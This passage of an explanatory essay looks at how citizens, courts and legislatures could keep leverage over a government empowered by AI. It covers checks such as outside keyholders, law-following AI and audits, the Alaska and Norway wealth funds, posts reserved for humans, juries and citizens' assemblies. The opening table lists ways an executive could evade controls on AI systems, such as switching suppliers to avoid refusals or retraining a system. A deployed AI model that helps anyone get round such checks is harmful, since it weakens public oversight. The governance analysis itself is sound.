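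| **4** | AI and direct data access for courts, auditors and the opposition | Cut off the data and ignore orders to restore it |
| **5** | Independent audits and public logs | Dismiss the auditors, or use systems that do not keep logs |
| **6** | Independent suppliers | Claim an emergency and buy from one company |
| **7** | Refusals that a company has written | Use another supplier |

The top two checks can stop an abuse before it happens, whereas audits and data access mostly help others discover it. Discovery is still valuable if a court or legislature can act on it. Divided armed forces are hard to rank because they could come near the top if some answered to elected officials other than the president, but near the bottom if the president could take command of them all.

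This ranking is uncertain because no government has tested outside keyholders or law-following AI against a leader determined to seize power. Expiring powers have a much longer record, but Section 702 shows that they can fail slowly even when the law works as Congress wrote it. Combining the top three checks would be safer than relying on any one of them. For example, a law-following system should stop using a power once it has lapsed, and outside keyholders could prevent the executive from retraining the system to keep using it.

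In December 2024, South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late in the evening and sent troops to the parliament. The constitution required him to lift it if a majority of the parliament's members demanded this. Within about three hours, 190 of the 300 members had entered the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. The rule worked partly because many soldiers were reluctant to use force against the legislators, a reluctance that machines built only to obey the president would not have had.

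## How could people keep leverage over the state?

People have leverage over a government when they can withhold something it needs. A new payment or right may improve their lives without giving them any leverage, because a government that grants it can also take it away. So the test for each proposal is whether it gives people control over something the government needs.

Workers' leverage over the state depends as much on the cost of replacing them as on the value of their work. If a strike would cost a government 100, but it could replace the strikers with machines for 30, it will not concede more than 30. AI can therefore reduce workers' leverage by making them cheaper to replace, even if their work remains just as valuable.

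| Proposal | Does it give people something rulers need? | How rulers could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| **Payments from AI taxes or a public fund** | No | Cut them in the budget |
| **Shares that people own** | Only if the shares carry enough votes to control an important company | Seize or dilute them |
| **A share of computing power** | Rarely | Have the data centre cut off access |
| **AI that makes workers more productive** | Yes, while people still add something | Wait until AI can do the whole job |
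| **Posts reserved for humans** | Yes | Repeal the law or fill the posts with loyalists |
| **Votes and citizens' assemblies** | Sometimes, if rival leaders need public support | Rig the election or ignore the assembly |
| **AI for monitoring and organising** | No, but it helps people use the leverage they have | Block the tools or arrest the organisers |

### Taxing AI and sharing the money

Most plans for sharing the gains from AI start with a tax or a public fund. In 2025 Amodei suggested that AI companies could pay the government perhaps 3% of the revenue from their models. Later that year, Anthropic listed national funds with stakes in AI and taxes on computing power among ideas worth studying, but did not endorse them. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Drago and Laine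 suggest a fund that owns part of highly automated companies and pays a set percentage to citizens, or a constitutional duty requiring governments to meet basic needs.

These plans could prevent a great deal of poverty, but they fail the test, since the government would not need the citizens it paid.

The tax might also become hard to collect. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and pays cooks, cleaners and gardeners, so the state can tax its profits and sales and the workers' wages. If the family converted the factory to make robots that did the housework and grew its food, no money would change hands and these taxes would raise nothing.

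A wealth tax could still apply to the factory. In September 2026 the economist Kaushik Basu called in Mint for a special tax on the super-rich, with the proceeds going to people below a certain income. If the family's factory and robots were worth $10 billion, a 2% tax would raise $200 million a year, although officials would have to value assets that nobody trades. Basu worries that oligarchs with swarms of AI agents could become more powerful than most governments. A wealth tax would weaken these oligarchs, but it would transfer their power to the state rather than the public.

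Paying only people with low incomes also gives fewer voters a reason to defend the payments. Alaska pays almost everyone, so it is a good test of how well a large group of recipients protects payments.

### How Alaska's governor halved the dividend

Since 1976 Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least 25% of its mineral royalties and some related income into the Permanent Fund. The state cannot spend the fund's principal without amending the constitution, but it can spend the investment income, and it has used some of that to pay residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The formula in state law takes half of 21% of the fund's net income over five years and divides it equally among eligible residents.

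In 2016 the legislature followed the formula and approved about $1.362 billion for dividends. Oil revenue had collapsed, and Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut the amount to $695.65 million. Anchorage Daily News' *Gov. Walker's veto cuts Alaska Permanent Fund dividends to $1,022* (2016) reported that residents would otherwise have received an estimated $2,052 each. The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* lists payments of $1,022 to 638,178 people, and its *2016 PFD Supplemental Payment* (2017) put the unpaid remainder at $1,030 each, which matches that estimate.

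Overriding the veto required the support of three-quarters of the legislators, but they never held a vote. One current and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature commit the fund's income to dividends permanently. The state's supreme court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (Winfree, 2017). The amendment allows permanent commitments of money going into the fund, but the legislature has to approve spending from the fund's income every year, and the governor can veto that spending.

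A legal formula set Alaska's dividend, which had been paid for more than 30 years and went to about 86% of the population, yet one official could still halve it.

Recipients had some political influence. In 1999 Alaska asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to balance the budget. In the Alaska Division of Elections' *Official Election Pamphlet* (1999), former governor Jay Hammond warned them not to "hand politicians our checkbook". About 83% voted no. The vote was only advisory, but the dividend formula lasted another 17 years.

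After the veto, state senator Mike Dunleavy sponsored a bill to pay residents the missing money. The legislature's lawyer, Hilary Martin, explained in *Supplemental dividend appropriation bills* that he would need two bills, one to provide the money and another to order officials to pay it out. Dunleavy's effort failed, but he won the governorship in 2018 after promising larger dividends.

Electing a sympathetic governor did not restore the formula either. The legislature had cut the 2017 dividend itself, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto* (2017), and it could keep cutting dividends. Governor Dunleavy proposed about $3,600 a person for 2026, but according to El Cronista's *Alaska sends $1,200 payments in October* (2026), the legislature settled on $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs.

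Alaska also abolished its personal income tax in 1980. Keeping the tax would have given residents something to withhold and the state a reason to care about their earnings, whereas the dividend made residents depend on the state.

### What protects Norway's fund?

Norway's constitution does not protect its oil fund. Parliament must approve every transfer from the fund to the government's budget, and a simple majority could in principle spend all of it. Since 2001, a guideline has limited withdrawals over time to the fund's expected real return, which the government estimated at 4% until 2017 and 3% since then. The government can withdraw more in a crisis, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic.

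Norway's fund is much larger than Alaska's, both in total and per person. Its manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, valued it at 19,742 billion kroner at the end of 2024, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Alaska's fund held $54 billion in 2016, or about $73,000 for each resident.

Norway's main parties have largely kept to the guideline because they agree on it and expect voters to care about it. The fund also pays for public services instead of yearly cheques, so there is no single payment for politicians to fight over. And the state still needs Norwegians' work and taxes.

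Alaska could make its dividend safer by putting the payment formula in the state constitution, which already protects the fund's principal. A governor could then no longer veto the payment. But even a constitutional payment gives people nothing to withhold from a ruler who ignores the courts.

### Owning shares and chips

Governments have also begun to give people investments directly. A 2025 US law created "Trump Accounts", which put $1,000 into stock-market funds for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. With a real return of 5% a year, that would grow to about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. Withdrawing 4% of it a year would provide $96, so the accounts would have to be hundreds of times larger to replace a wage.

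Widespread ownership also may not last. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a few businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry. A government could avoid this by giving people shares they cannot sell.

Small shareholders may receive income without gaining any control. Carvalho describes an investor who buys 51% of a $100 billion company and uses it to buy 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each. Each of those buys 51% of ten companies worth $1 billion each. The investor then controls companies worth $300 billion in total, with a right to only about 30% of their profits. The other owners are entitled to the rest but can be outvoted every time.

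Public ownership can have the same weakness. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but promised to vote with the company's board on most questions. Shares would pass the test if, for example, citizens held a voting majority in the company that ran the army's AI and could elect its directors. The government would then have to bargain with the citizens or seize the company.

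Even a democratic government can seize private assets. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt ordered Americans to sell most of their gold to the government at $20.67 an ounce. The next year the government raised the official price to $35.

Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or serving on company boards. The ban would keep machines from replacing human owners, but a single person could still own nearly everything.

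OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested giving everyone a share of the world's AI capacity, which they could use, sell or donate. But they would depend on whoever ran the computers. Drago and Laine recommend confidential computing, which lets people use a data centre with proof that its operator cannot read their work, though the operator could still switch the machines off.

A chip at home is harder to take away. If a million households had one each, they would own ten times as many chips as the Colossus data centre had when it opened. But they would struggle to train a large model together over ordinary internet connections, and a government with its own data centres would not need their help.

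### Keeping people useful

Drago and Laine argue that changes to institutions "alone won't be stable" if rulers lose their reason to care about people. Their main remedy is to make people more useful by developing AI that works with them instead of replacing them. For example, a small business could train a model on its local knowledge and keep the data away from the large AI companies.

A longer-term proposal is to give each person AI agents closely matched to their values and judgment. The agents would earn money for that person, and the state would tax the person's income instead of the agents' activities. This would bring back a form of state dependence on taxpayers, but only if people contributed something their agents lacked. Otherwise, a government could take over the agents and keep all their earnings.

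This remedy passes the test better than any payment, but it may not last long. Drago and Laine used METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. On that trend, they expected AI to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in almost seven years, or about 12 doublings. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months at that level of reliability, which would shorten the wait to about four years from 2025.

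The two researchers acknowledge that the remedy is temporary. They want to use the extra time to spread ownership and strengthen democracy before people lose their economic value.

### Posts that only humans may fill

A law could keep the state dependent on people even when machines can do their jobs. It might require a human to command armed robots, approve arrests or decide criminal cases.

The more people an army needs to operate its machines, the harder it is to staff it only with those who would obey an illegal order. Suppose an army has 100,000 armed machines and 100,000 soldiers, of whom 1% would obey any order. If the law requires one human operator for every 1,000 machines, the president needs 100 people and can choose them all from the 1,000 loyalists. If it requires one for every ten machines, he needs 10,000, and at least 9,000 of them might refuse an illegal order. Choosing operators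 by lot would help even more, because a randomly chosen group of 100 would include only one loyalist on average.

Requiring human operators would make armed forces slower and more expensive, which is a serious problem if a rival country has no such rule. Governments could reduce this problem by applying the rule only to forces used at home, provided that the president could not use the other forces there.

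Human officials provide less protection if they approve whatever the software recommends. With some exceptions, European data protection law gives people the right not to have important decisions about them made by a machine alone. But an official with two minutes to review each case can do little more than approve the machine's recommendation.

Juries are harder for a government to control because their members change with every trial. In 1985 a British jury acquitted Clive Ponting, a civil servant who had leaked documents about the sinking of an Argentine warship, even though the judge had left him almost no legal defence. Juries can also protect a minority. If 10% of people think a law is unjust, a random jury of 12 has a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of including at least one of them. If the verdict has to be unanimous, that person can block a conviction.

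Juries can also protect a cruel majority. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted the two men who had murdered Emmett Till, a 14-year-old Black boy. The men later admitted the killing to a magazine.

A legislature can repeal any of these requirements, but while they remain in force, the people in the posts can refuse to cooperate, including with an illegal attempt to remove them.

### Elections and citizens' assemblies

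Universal suffrage gives people leverage only while rival politicians need their votes.

Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators and minor officials by lot, as ancient Athens did. He thinks people chosen this way would represent ordinary people better than politicians with ties to AI companies. If 60% of the public favours a policy, there is a 97% chance that more than half of 100 randomly chosen people will favour it, at least before anyone lobbies them.

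Carvalho admits that selecting legislators at random could reduce expertise and accountability. Voters can't punish a member who won't stand for re-election. He accepts these risks because he thinks that AI can supply expertise and that the greater danger is a small elite running the government for itself. But legislators who relied on AI for expertise would have to trust whoever supplied the AI.

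An assembly's influence depends on what happens to its advice. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. The ban was in the constitution, so the government could not change it without a referendum. In 2018, 66% of voters approved the change. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them.

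### Can AI help people deliberate?

Some assemblies may soon use AI to find points of agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this with 5,734 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question, and an AI system drafted several statements the group might support. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts and helped choose one. The members then criticised that draft, and the system revised it.

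For comparison, some participants acted as mediators and wrote their own statements. Group members preferred the AI's statements 56% of the time, and their views tended to move closer together during the process. The researchers found similar results in a later online citizens' assembly of about 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population.

The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the AI's advantage over professional mediators might be smaller. The system also did not check whether people's opinions rested on false claims.

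In 2019 researchers brought more than 500 American voters together for a weekend of discussion led by human moderators. James Fishkin and colleagues (2024) reported in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that these voters still voted differently from a control group about a year later. Stanford researchers later ran an online version with 962 people, in which software moderated the small groups.

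Better deliberation may change what people ask for, but a government can still refuse. Politicians could also use deliberation tools to find out how little they need to concede.

### Watching officials and organising

Drago and Laine suggest an AI platform that would track which companies lobbied for a bill and what changes they were probably seeking. Brazilian volunteers built a simpler tool in 2016 to search politicians' expense claims for suspicious payments. It found many, but the volunteers could not make anyone repay the money.

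Organising tools could help more, because people often stay at home when they expect others to do so. Suppose strikers gain if at least 100,000 people take part but end up worse off if fewer do. An app could call the strike only after 100,000 people had pledged to join, so nobody would have to go first. The app would have to exclude fake accounts and keep the names secret from the police. The state could still ignore even a very large strike if the strikers' work had no value.

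AI still depends on some things that people can withhold, including permission to build. According to the research group Data Center Watch, local opposition helped block $18 billion of American data-centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and helped delay another $46 billion. A national government could override local planning rules, and residents have less leverage once construction begins. Before then, they could ask for something more lasting than a park or lower electricity bills, such as voting shares in the project.

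### Why spread leverage so widely?

If selectorate theory is right, a leader who needs only generals or engineers can reward them alone, while one who needs millions of people has more reason to provide things everyone can use.

A large majority can still do great harm. If a law makes 60 people better off by 1 unit each and the other 40 worse off by 5 units each, the majority gains 60 and the minority loses 200. The law still passes 60 to 40 if everyone votes in their own interest.

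Some people may have no vote. In 1959 Swiss men rejected women's suffrage in national elections by about two to one, and women did not gain it until 1971. Alaska originally planned to pay larger dividends to people who had lived there longer. The US Supreme Court ruled against the plan in 1982, and the state paid everyone the same $1,000.

Foreigners and future generations have even less influence. Voters might support an AI race that made their country richer while endangering everyone else. KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026) reports that the governor's $3,600 dividend would have used about half of the state's savings, which would have been popular with many current residents but bad for later ones. Norway's 3% guideline for spending from its wealth fund protects future Norwegians better. If the government spent 6% every year while the fund earned a real return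 of 3%, the fund would lose half its real value in about 23 years.

### Who would enforce minority rights?

Rights and independent expert bodies can protect people whom voters ignore. For example, a court can strike down a discriminatory law, and a panel of economists can warn that a government is spending its savings too quickly. But these bodies also need someone who can enforce their decisions.

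In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Georgia defied the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. Within a few years, the federal government had forced most of the Cherokee to move west, and thousands died. Black pupils in Arkansas fared better in 1957 because President Eisenhower was willing to enforce a court ruling in their favor.

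A majority has its own reason to enforce minority rights if its members might be in the minority next time. Suppose mistreating a minority gives each member of the majority 5 and costs each victim 20. If a person has a probability p of being among the victims, mistreatment leaves that person worse off on average when

20p > 5(1 − p),

or when p is more than 20%. If three equal groups take turns being excluded, everyone's risk is 33%, so all of them should prefer strong rights. A permanent majority faces no such risk. Madison's hope that shifting alliances would protect minorities therefore works least well for the groups that need it most.

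Permanent minorities need allies or some leverage of their own. Requiring some keyholders or operators to come from minority groups would help, provided those groups chose them. Foreigners can sometimes rely on their own governments to retaliate.

Future people cannot retaliate or bargain. Hungary created an independent parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2007 to defend their interests. In 2012, under Viktor Orbán's government, the commissioner became a deputy in another office, with weaker powers.
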